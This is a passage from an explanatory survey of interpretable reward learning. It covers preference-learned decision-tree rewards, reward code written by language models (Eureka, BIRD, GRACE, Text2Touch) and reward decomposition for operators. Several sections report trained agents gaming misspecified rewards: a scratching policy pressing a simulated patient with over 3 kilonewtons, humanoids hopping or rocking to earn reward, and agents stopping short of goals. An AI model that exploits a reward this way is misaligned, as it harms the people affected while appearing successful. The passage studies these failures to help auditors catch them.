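4. **Prune it.** It removes questions one at a time, then keeps the version with the best balance between few errors and few leaves.

Suppose A, B and C are four-step flights from Chase. A beat B and C, B beat C, and the first stage gives them scores of 8, 4 and 0.

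| Flight | Score per step | Steps above 50 | Steps below 50 | Return under the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.375 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.125 |

Before the tree has any questions, every step earns the overall average of 1. All three flights then have a return of 4, and the program counts ties as errors, so it gets all three preferences wrong. Asking whether the altitude is below 50 produces two leaves:

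above 50: (4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.375

below 50: (1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 0.25

The returns in the last column now rank the flights correctly. Suppose the program could also test distance, and that one step of A and two steps of C were far from the other jet. Testing distance would give B a return of 4.44 and A 4.00, which gets one preference wrong, so the program tests altitude instead. This leaves no errors, so no further test can improve the result. Pruning keeps the altitude test because removing it would bring back all three errors.

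The second stage is crude. Flight B's step below 50 counts as much as each of its three good steps, and if A had spent a step pointing the wrong way, that step would count as 2. The method relies on bad steps occurring mostly in bad flights. Bewley and colleagues still found it more robust than several complicated alternatives, and anyone can trace a leaf's reward to particular flights.

After each flight, the program compares that flight with about five earlier ones, rebuilds the tree from scratch, and gives it to the agent for the next flight. At every step, the agent searches for the sequence of ten actions with the highest total reward and takes only the first action. It predicts the effects of its actions with five neural networks, which the researchers trained beforehand on random flying and did not update afterwards.

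The planner uses only the latest tree, so it carries nothing over from earlier rewards, unlike agents trained with BiPaRS or EXPADARD. Predicting a manoeuvre would still require the planner and the five networks as well as the tree.

Planning also saves time. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiments, reports results for a common type of agent that learns without a model of the aircraft. This agent needed about 50,000 flights to perform as well on Follow as the planner did after 200. That took nine hours instead of an hour or less, which would matter if a pilot had to be present to supply preferences.

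### How much performance the trees gave up

In the main experiments, each reward came from 1,000 preferences over 200 flights, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. They measured performance with the oracle regret ratio, "oracle" being their word for the formula that supplied the preferences:

regret ratio = (return using the formula − return using the learned reward) / (return using the formula − return from random actions)

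The formula is also used to calculate all three returns. A ratio of 0 means the agent did as well with the learned reward as with the formula, and 1 means it did no better than random. For example, if the three returns were −400, −480 and −2,400, the ratio would be 80/2,000 = 0.04.

The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets. The questions in the older trees were chosen by how well they grouped steps with similar scores, not by how many preferences they predicted wrongly.

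| Task | Neural network | Tree | Older tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The trees had about 20 leaves and performed worse than the networks. The shortfall was 12% of the gap between the formula and random flying on Follow, 7% on Chase and about 4% on Land. It is clearest on Follow, because the tree and network results overlapped considerably on Chase and Land. Even on Follow, flights from the best tree looked almost identical to those from the best network.

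A negative ratio means that the agent earned more under the formula when it trained on a different reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may be better shaped. This is plausible because the planner looks only ten steps ahead and tries a limited number of action sequences. Extra guidance could help it, as it helped the short-sighted cart. They did not test this explanation separately.

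The drop in performance from using a tree shrank as the formulas became more complicated. Bewley and colleagues wonder whether this is a general pattern but acknowledge that three tasks can't settle it. A tree should struggle with Follow, whose formula is a weighted sum of three features, because it gives the same reward to every step in a leaf and so can only approximate a steady slope with a series of jumps. A learned weighted sum could match the formula exactly and would be easier to read than 20 leaves, but the researchers considered weighted sums too limited for complex tasks and left them out of the comparison. The 12% drop is therefore the result of using a tree on this task, and another readable form might have avoided it.

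The trees predicted the preferences on Follow and Land more accurately than the networks did, but the agents that used the trees performed worse. This may be because the preferences the trees got wrong mattered more to the agents' performance.

The researchers also tested the trees and networks with less data and with incorrect preferences. Cutting the number of preferences or flights to a quarter caused no major drop in performance, and neither trees nor networks performed much worse until about 20% of the preferences were wrong. The trees' performance held up at least as well as the networks'. A formula also generated these errors, making them more likely when two flights were close in quality. Pilots who shared a mistaken habit would produce a different and probably more harmful kind of error.

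### Reading a tree with 17 leaves

The researchers looked more closely at the Chase tree with the best regret ratio. It had 17 leaves and used all four features in the formula. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.90 with the formula's on the training flights. It also included the altitude limit of 50 and gave a low reward for going below it.

They could trace that low reward to the leaf's data, which was 30 steps from only four flights. In 49 preferences, one of these flights was compared with a flight that had visited the neighbouring leaf on the other side of the limit, and the flight from this leaf lost every time. An auditor can judge this evidence directly. The comparisons are unanimous, but four flights is a small sample for a safety rule.

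The tree had several faults, which the researchers also found by reading it:

- **No ideal distance.** The lowest distance in any question was 43.3, so none of the distance questions separates the ideal 20 units from 40, or from a near-collision.
- **A leaf based on one step.** One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 units from the other jet. It contained a single step, from the flight with the eighth-best return.
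- **A leaf that was too broad.** Another leaf mixed good steps with a few very bad ones, and probably needed a further question about altitude.
- **Extra features.** The tree penalised moving away from the other jet, which isn't in the formula. This could be a mistake, or it could be useful shaping.

Finding the first fault is a success for readability, because anyone who knows that jets shouldn't touch could spot it before a flight. But the researchers knew the right distance because it was in their own formula. If the preferences came from pilots, a reader would have to know enough about flying to notice what was missing.

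The faults also predicted performance poorly. This tree had a regret ratio of −0.011, so the agent did slightly better with it than with the formula. Perhaps the chasing jet seldom got much closer than 43 units in a 20-second flight, so the missing rule would make little difference. In a longer chase, the rule might matter a great deal.

The tree included the altitude limit, but the agent still broke it in 8 of 500 test flights (1.6%), or about once every 21 minutes of flying. This tree was the best of ten, so a typical one may do worse. The tree shows that the agent loses reward by flying low, but test flights are needed to measure how often it does so anyway.

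A tree can also produce a report on a single flight. The researchers took one of the rare flights that broke the limit and listed which questions applied at each step. The rewards rose over the first 16 steps as the agent closed in, then fell sharply when it dropped below 50. A trainee might find such a report useful, though the paper only illustrates the idea. The researchers read their own trees and did not test whether a pilot, an instructor or an auditor could use them to predict a reward or find a fault.

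In Land, an agent that earned a positive reward at every step could gain by delaying the landing, so Bewley and colleagues made every reward zero or negative. A good step in Land may therefore have a reward of −2. In the other two tasks, flights have a fixed length and all rewards are zero or positive. The researchers found that using one sign throughout made trees easier to read, but they describe this as an impression that needs proper study.

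### Trees learned from people's preferences

An earlier study, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022), used preferences from people on simpler tasks. Sixty-two volunteers compared videos of recorded runs, ten pairs for each of four tasks. The resulting trees worked well for balancing a pendulum and for Lunar Lander, where agents did nearly as well as those trained on formula-based preferences. The method failed on the other two tasks, both times because it spread a run's score evenly over its steps.

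One of them was a car that had to drive round obstacles to a goal. When the car was near its starting line and far from the goal, the tree rewarded it for facing more than about 123 degrees away from the goal, because facing away was more common in successful runs. In many of those runs the car had begun by turning away to get round an obstacle, while in many failed runs it had driven straight at the goal and spent a long time stuck against an obstacle. Some of the trained cars made no attempt to reach the goal.

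In the other failure, an agent had to find its way through a maze to some food. Most recorded runs that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food. The tree therefore gave a high reward for being anywhere in that third, and the trained agent went there and stopped.

Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion, because the reward depends on something that merely accompanies success. The tree made the error easy to diagnose, because a question that rewards facing away from the goal looks wrong to almost anyone. In a neural reward model, someone would have to think of testing for it.

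Bewley and Lecue also had one of the researchers give preferences while an agent was learning Lunar Lander. They first stopped updating the tree after 100 runs, when it rewarded the lander for being close to the ground at any speed. The agent kept its speed up all the way down and crashed. They then spread the same number of comparisons over 190 runs. The new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the agent landed softly. Comparing more of the agent's runs corrected the reward without anyone having to edit the tree.

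### Trees that work on images

All these trees need a list of meaningful features, which a camera image doesn't provide. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) replaced each yes-or-no question with a small calculation on the raw input. The calculation gives a probability of going left or right, so an algorithm can train the whole tree at once, as it would a neural network.

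Such a tree can take its reward from the single most likely leaf, which a person can trace through a few decisions, or from a blend of all the leaves weighted by their probabilities, which guides the agent more smoothly but is much harder to trace. The table compares both methods with neural reward models. The cart-pole figures are average true rewards out of 200, and the digit-grid figures are percentages of the best possible return. The figures for the two Atari games are average scores over the middle half of results, using the better of two ways of training the tree.

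| Task | Single leaf | Blended leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, usual start | 200.0 | 190.9 | 156.3 |
| Cart-pole, start at the edge of the track | 7.7 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| Grid of digits 0 to 3 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Grid of digits 0 to 9 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The readable version does only slightly worse on the grids, where each square shows a handwritten digit and the digit is the reward. It does much worse on the Atari games, where an agent trained on the single leaf's reward scores about a third as much as one trained on the network's reward, or less. Kalra and Brown suspect that a single leaf gives too sparse a reward for a hard task. The same trade-off appeared with EXPRD.

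The cart-pole rows show a compensating benefit of a readable reward, which is that people can find its faults by inspecting it. The formula behind the preferences required the pole to stay upright and the cart to stay on the track. In the training runs, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the preferences contained almost no information about the track. Plots of the tree's just three decisions showed that the reward depended mostly on the pole's angle and set no clear limit on the cart's position. Agents did very well from the usual start but failed when they started at the edge. The neural reward had the same fault, but the researchers had to train agents and move the starting point to find it.

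Decision trees are harder to interpret when the inputs are images, because the decisions no longer correspond to named features. Kalra and Brown looked at heat maps of the pixels, or at the game frames that each decision sent most strongly to the left and right. Like the saliency maps for neural rewards, these pictures also need interpretation. Their tree for ten digits had four levels of decisions and performed well, but they found it hard to explain.

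In Beam Rider, the player scores by shooting enemy ships, and the screen flashes yellow both when a ship explodes and when the player loses a life. Game frames suggested that the tree had confused the two events, since it gave a high reward just before a hit and none for the hit itself. The trained agents moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural reward did the same, but the researchers had found no warning in that reward beforehand.

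## Reward code written by language models

A decision tree can contain only yes-or-no questions and fixed rewards, so using one reduced performance on the jet task whose true reward was a simple weighted sum. A computer program can contain a tree, a weighted sum or almost any other formula, and a person can still read it line by line. Language models can now write such programs, and an automatic search can keep the ones that train good agents, which produces a learned reward that looks like one a programmer designed.

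### Write, train, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this search its best-known form. It runs in a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. Each program that runs without errors trains a policy.
3. A separate measure, such as how often the robot succeeds, scores the policies, and the search keeps the best program.
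4. The language model receives that program, its score and a record of how each term's value changed during training. It then writes 16 revisions.

Eureka ran its five-round search five times, generating 400 reward programs per task. Without the record of separate reward terms, its average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

The paper shows a program for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target angle. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a bonus for being close. Another revision added a term called "angular velocity penalty", with a weight of 0.2:

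penalty = exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) if speed is above 0.5, otherwise 0

The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, although its name suggests the opposite. It is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6, 0.016 at a speed of 1, and almost nothing at a speed of 2. An agent that is spinning the object too fast can therefore escape the penalty by spinning it even faster. A reader can discover this by evaluating the formula at two speeds, but one who trusts the name will miss it. The search may keep such a term anyway, because it selects programs by how well the trained hand performs.

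Using a March 2023 version of GPT-4, Eureka wrote rewards that beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses Eureka's loop and has to try many reward programs. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the average generated reward fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one. They also note that Eureka depends on a person to define success. In their system, language models derive the measure of success from a written description, which saves work but gives an auditor a second machine-written program to check.

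### What the search changes

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs competing versions of the loop under the same conditions. It compares six published methods, including Eureka, on 21 tasks from four suites. Meta-World has a robot arm do simple jobs such as opening a drawer, MuJoCo has simple bodies that hop or swim, Assistax has a robot arm care for a patient, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid walk and crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and nearly every search trained 40 policies. (One method, CARD, trained only four and ran on two of the suites.)

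A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising programs instead of a single winner, did best on three suites and came second on HumanoidBench. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
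- ranking programs by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final version

With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, about one useless choice could be expected to look clearly helpful by luck.

Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is probably because most of the programs are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, though they did not count the edits. If they are right, the language model is tuning by trial and error much as human designers do, only faster, and its coefficients may likewise suit one learning algorithm without reflecting anyone's priorities.

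The researchers also measured how far the best reward in each round was from the human-written reference reward that comes with each task. They used the EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer. Among 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the reference also had almost no relationship with its benchmark score. So the search found rewards that trained better agents without getting closer to the human designers' formula. The distances were measured on steps taken by competent policies, so they could miss a trap like the Mirage reward.

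### High scores and bad behaviour

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated how fully the task was completed in 257 video clips. They didn't know which method had produced each clip. The table puts scores and ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
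| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations on the last two suites seem to have different causes. In Assistax, the raters judged policies more favorably than the benchmark did because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, so the problem may lie more with the videos than with the benchmark's scores. HumanoidBench rewards a humanoid for staying upright and moving at the right speed with little effort, but the raters gave lower scores because they didn't regard much of what they saw as walking. Nine of the 67 learned policies in the clips earned at least 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned similar rewards, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place.

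The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The hopping and rocking policies are stronger evidence, because anyone can run them and see that the reference reward accepts them. People wrote that reward, and five of the six methods in the main comparison could use it or a similar score to guide their searches. An auditor who read only the language model's program would miss a fault in the measure used to select it.

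The most worrying example is a policy trained to scratch a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy also scored poorly on a second Assistax reward, which represents the patient's preferences.

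### The line that isn't there

The paper doesn't print the reward program behind the scratching policy, so the cause could be a missing force penalty, a penalty with too small a weight, or something else. These faults would look very different to someone reading the code. Suppose a program gives 1 point for every step with the tool on the itch, and consider four ways of handling force:

| Force penalty | Reward at 5 newtons | Reward at 3,000 newtons |
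|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per newton | 0.995 | −2 |
| 0.0001 per newton | 0.9995 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 per newton, up to 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.8 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The second and third versions have a line about force, which prompts a reader to ask what happens when the force is very large. A little arithmetic then reveals the fault. Every line of the fourth version is correct and none of them raises that question, so a reader can find the fault only by already knowing that a robot can press too hard.

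Even the first version may not prevent a brief, violent push. An Assistax run lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy that presses gently throughout earns 995 points. If it presses with 3,000 newtons for a single step, it still earns about 992, only 0.3% less, because the large penalty applies to just that step. Assistax's own reference reward includes terms for contact force, and the scratching policy still scored well on it. A separate limit on force, like the clinical limits that Zhao favours, would rule out this trade-off.

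Code makes some omissions easier to find. A simple tool can list every variable the simulator provides and mark those the reward never uses. If "contact force" is marked, someone will probably ask why. Many variables will be marked, though, and leaving out most of them will be harmless. The tool also can't list a hazard that the simulator doesn't measure, such as the patient's fear. The auditor therefore still needs a list of what can go wrong, written by people who know the task, like the one Knox and colleagues used for driving.

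### Programs inferred from demonstrations

Omissions also occur when a language model infers the reward from examples of good behaviour. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a model recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random. The model writes programs that should give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the random agent's. It then receives states that a program scored wrongly and revises the program. The method can also train an agent on the best program and add that agent's states to the examples that should score low, which helps expose loopholes.

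GRACE needs little data. On BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, it used eight expert runs per task, while GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network, used 2,000. When one reward had to cover many tasks, agents succeeded 92% of the time with GRACE, 31% with GAIL and 95% with the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, agents trained on GRACE's programs scored about 5,800 to 5,900, lower than GAIL's score of about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect this is because language models struggle to reason about long lists of numbers.

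In one BabyAI task, the agent has to open two doors in a given order, and GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. In another, the agent has to move two balls into the correct rooms, and the reward sometimes checked only that the agent had picked them up and dropped them. An expert always opens the doors in the right order, and a randomly moving agent probably seldom opens both. The search can therefore fit most of the examples without a rule about order. Adding a recording of the mistake to the examples fixes the problem, but someone has to think of the mistake first, or a trained agent has to make it.

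The printed programs vary a lot in readability. One, for setting a timer on a phone, has clearly named functions and gives the full 100 points once the right digits are on the screen. According to a comment in the code, this counts as success even if the timer isn't running. A reader can see that choice at once and decide whether it is acceptable.

The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, refers to its inputs only by number, so a reader needs the simulator's documentation to learn what "feature 5" measures. The comments also wrongly describe a strong bonus for negative values of feature 0. The code adds twice the smaller of 0 and the feature's value, which subtracts 2 points when the value is −1, and a later line subtracts another 0.5. A value of +1 loses only 2 points in total, so the program penalises negative values more than positive ones.

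Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards earned nearly as much as those trained on the true reward (about 2,140 compared with 2,210), so testing the agents would not have prompted anyone to look for the mistake. Comments help make code seem readable, but they don't affect the reward, so the search does not select for accurate ones.

### Shorter code and better understanding

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, compare machine-written rewards with a carefully tuned human-written one. A robot hand with touch sensors has to keep an object off its palm while rotating it. The simulator provides more than 70 variables. Five language models wrote rewards, and the researchers tested three of the resulting policies on a real hand:

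| Author of the reward | Rotations in simulation | Seconds before the run ended | Rotations on the real hand | Variables used | Lines of code | Halstead volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 66 | 111 | 2,576 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 7 | 24 | 370 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 8 | 35 | 317 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 12 | 43 | 994 |

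The seconds in the third column are also from simulation, where a run lasts at most 30 seconds. Halstead volume is a measure of program size:

volume = number of symbols × log₂(number of different symbols)

A program of 40 symbols, 16 of them different, has a volume of 40 × 4 = 160.

The machine-written rewards used far less code than the human-written one and produced policies that rotated objects more. In simulation, these policies handled objects faster but less stably, and their runs ended three or four seconds earlier. On the real hand, however, all three lasted at least as long as the policy trained on the human-written reward. Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies had learned to react to small changes in contact, which real touch sensors convey better than simulated ones. However, the GPT-4o policy rotated objects less than the human-reward policy in three of the six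 combinations of palm direction and rotation axis.

The researchers present the shorter code as more interpretable. With seven variables instead of 66, it is probably easier to trace a reward to its reasons or predict its value. But neither measure of length depends on what the code means, so renaming "force" to "x7" throughout a program leaves its length and Halstead volume unchanged. In the scratching example, the version without a force penalty is the shortest of the four and the most dangerous.

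Short code can also make omissions harder to judge. The human-written reward for the hand includes several overlapping terms for smooth movement, while the machine-written ones mostly consist of contact, position and a bonus for success. Someone reading the seven-variable reward has to decide whether it should have included any of the 60 or more unused variables. Some of the extra human-written terms may be unnecessary, while others may prevent a problem the designers once saw, and a reader can't tell which from the number of lines. A direct test would be to give engineers copies of both programs, some with a term deleted or a sign reversed, and count how many of the faults they find.

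One of the other two models, o3-mini, added comments that linked each weight to the results of earlier training. These could help an auditor find out where a number came from, but the auditor would need to check them against the training records, because the Hopper comments were wrong about even the sign of a term.

### What people review

People take part in several of these methods, usually by judging behaviour while the language model writes the code. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and the model revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people then compared videos, and a large majority preferred the new runner to the slightly faster one from the fully automatic search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes similar steps in other systems. The original version of REvolve uses people's preferences and criticisms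 to improve rewards for tasks such as driving.

In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), a model that can watch video does much of this reviewing. The paper gives the example of a four-legged robot told to trot, which might pull itself along with its front legs, dragging the back ones, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. ROOT records the planned change to each reward program, its intended effect and what the trained robot then did. It also keeps the failures, so a later revision can return to an earlier program.

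People preferred ROOT's results to those of other methods in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons. The quality measures sometimes ranked the methods differently. For a sideways crab crawl, ROOT got the highest rating from a video model, 4.44 out of 5, but scored only 48% on a measure of whether the feet touched the ground in the right pattern. Another method, which the video model rated 2.72, scored 65% on that measure.

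The Assistax ratings showed that judging behavior from video can reveal a dragging leg but not a dangerous force. The BIRD researchers also found that their automatic judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the important part. They filmed the clips again after a person noticed the problem.

Experts could instead contribute at the start by writing the first reward. For a selection of two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the human-written reward as its first program. The final rewards did better than both the human-written ones and those Eureka found alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward. An expert could therefore include the force penalty and let the search set the numbers. But the search keeps whichever revision scores best, so if the score ignores force, a revision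 that deletes the penalty can be selected. Someone would have to compare the final program with the first to check whether the penalty is still there.

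## Explaining single decisions to an operator

An operator supervising a car may need to know why it is braking now. The reward formula alone can't explain this because it is the same in every situation. Reward decomposition is meant to explain it by estimating a separate value for each named part of the reward, so the operator can see which parts favour braking and which count against it.

### Adding up the parts

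Many agents choose actions by comparing Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

Suppose the reward for each step is the sum of a progress reward, a collision penalty and a comfort penalty. Put all the progress rewards together, with their discounts, and do the same for the other terms. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

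Q(s, a) = Q_progress(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a)

or, for any set of terms c, Q(s, a) = sum of Q_c(s, a). This is exact as long as every part refers to the same policy.

Take a car approaching a junction, with these estimates:

| Term | Proceed | Brake | Brake minus proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Collision | −9 | −1 | +8 |
| Comfort | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −3 | 0 | +3 |

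Braking is 3 points better in total, and the last column shows why. It sacrifices some progress and a little comfort but avoids a much larger expected loss from collisions. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of comparison as a "reward difference explanation", usually shown as a bar chart.

An operator still needs to know how many points the reward assigns to each outcome to interpret the bars. A collision value of −9 could mean a 9% chance of a crash with a 100-point penalty or a 0.9% chance of one with a 1,000-point penalty (ignoring discounting).

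With many terms, even the differences become hard to take in. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation. For the car, the calculation goes like this:

1. Add up the disadvantages of braking, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
2. Collect its advantages, largest first, until they total more than 5. Collision alone gives 8, so the list stops there.
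3. Leave out the smallest advantage on that list, and find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Nothing remains here, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the larger one, progress.

The explanation is that the lower collision risk outweighs the lost progress. Comfort drops out because it didn't matter to the choice.

Erwig and colleagues tried an earlier version on an agent that collected fruit on a grid while lightning struck at random. The agent had nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. When they compared moving right with moving left, a single fruit gave moving right an advantage of 0.14, enough to outweigh disadvantages of about 0.12. In the vast majority of comparisons, one reward type was enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

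### Terms that add up and mean something

The explanation depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the car keeps separate estimates for hitting pedestrians and hitting vehicles, and the collision advantage of 8 splits into 4.5 and 3.5. Neither part exceeds 5, so the explanation needs both. Without the smaller part, the collision advantage would be 4.5, which progress alone can't outweigh, so the explanation must include comfort again. The minimal explanation now includes every term, although the car and its choice are the same.

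The reward also has to be a sum of its terms if an operator is to see how much each one contributes to a decision. The driving reward in *Beyond Policy Support* multiplies progress by factors such as speed and comfort, so the contribution of each factor depends on all the others. The sepsis reward that Raghu and colleagues used is a sum, so a doctor could in principle see how much survival and lactate each contribute to the choice of a dose. For a tree reward, the explanation could show one bar for each leaf.

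An undivided neural reward model outputs one number per step, so a chart explaining that step's reward would have only one bar. Some networks compute the number as a sum, but the terms are unlabeled, and Nadaf found that the components that contribute most to the sum don't necessarily have the largest effects. A designer could instead train a separate network for each named outcome. Each bar would then have a label, but nobody could trace why it has the value it does.

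The parts are also hard to work out after training, because different parts can give the same total. The car's −3 could be 6 − 9 or 1 − 4. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves a related result, that an agent's ordinary Q-values aren't enough to recover the future states it expects. The agent therefore has to learn the parts during training, or someone has to estimate them by running the finished policy in a simulator.

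*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by time, showing when the agent expects rewards to arrive, which a chart of named terms doesn't show. The timing matters to an operator because an expected collision loss in the next second is more urgent than the same loss spread over the next minute.

### When the bars are wrong

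The bars show the agent's estimates, which can be wrong. If the car's sensors miss a cyclist, the collision value for proceeding might be −0.5 instead of −9. Proceeding then scores 5.5 against 0 for braking, and the chart accurately shows why the agent made a dangerous choice. An operator who can see the cyclist could notice that the collision bar is much too small, but not if they are relying on a display fed by the same faulty sensors.

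Some training methods produce misleading bars even when the sensors work. A method called HRA trains each part as if the agent will then maximise that part alone. Suppose an agent can step one way to a treasure worth 15 or the other way to gold worth 10, and taking either ends the run. With γ = 0.99, HRA gives waiting one step a value of 0.99 × 15 + 0.99 × 10 = 24.75, because it calculates the treasure part as if the agent will take the treasure next and the gold part as if it will take the gold. Taking the treasure is worth only 15, so the agent waits forever. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a small grid, where an HRA agent stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The bars revealed the cause, because they included gold that the agent would never collect.

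Their own method updates every part on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the best total. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. There is no such proof for neural networks, although the network version came very close to the exact values on the grid.

They also used the bars to inspect agents on Lunar Lander. With HRA, some terms that could only be penalties had large positive estimates, an obvious error that the total would have hidden. In a successful agent, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined its choices near the landing pad, where crashing should have been the main concern, and the true reward had hardly any influence.

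By the theorem about potentials, potential-based shaping adds up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so its bar should be the same for every action and cancel when two actions are compared. If a difference chart shows a tall shaping bar, a designer can therefore infer that either the shaping isn't potential-based or the estimates are off.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack something in one of four areas. One group saw only the game, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing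 what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote better descriptions than people who didn't (p = .0123). But only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the group that saw the game alone (p = .005). The bars probably helped, but the study doesn't establish that they are enough by themselves.

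The bars also exposed a fault in the agent's predictions, which included heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned with SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring, and that exploration included random attacks on allies. The trained agent no longer explored and apparently attacked allies only when it had no other option, so the predicted penalties were far too large.

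Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. About half the participants saw bars, so if bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would have seen them is roughly 1 in 256. But only about an eighth of the people who saw bars noticed the problem, so an operator with the right chart may still miss the error.

The results for predicting the agent's actions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next and did not improve with practice:

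- At four decisions, at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted correctly, so there was little room to help.
- At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best.
- At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Everyone who had only reward bars got one of these wrong.
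- At one where the agent ignored a threat to an ally, most people were wrong, but 68% of those who were right had seen bars.

The extra information also took time to use. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

### Working out what an agent values

Later studies gave participants the easier task of judging agents' priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 127 online participants who looked at simulated highway drivers and 159 who looked at Pacman players. The researchers had trained each agent with different reward weights. Participants had to decide, for example, whether a driver prioritised speed or changing lanes.

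Half the conditions used reward bars with still images, and half used short videos without bars. The images and videos came either from typical moments or from moments when the agent's choice greatly affected its expected return. Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both the highway setting (p < .02 for each comparison) and Pacman (p < .001). Choosing important moments improved the answers only for people who saw Pacman videos.

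Part of this success comes from the task itself. Participants were asked whether an agent values speed or lane changes more, and a chart that divides expected reward into those two components nearly gives the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Pacman, they determined the correct answers partly by looking at the same Q-values that the bars display. They also trained the agents with HRA, so the bars could mislead people about what an agent will do. The researchers didn't ask participants to predict the agents' actions, so a participant could score full marks without noticing this problem.

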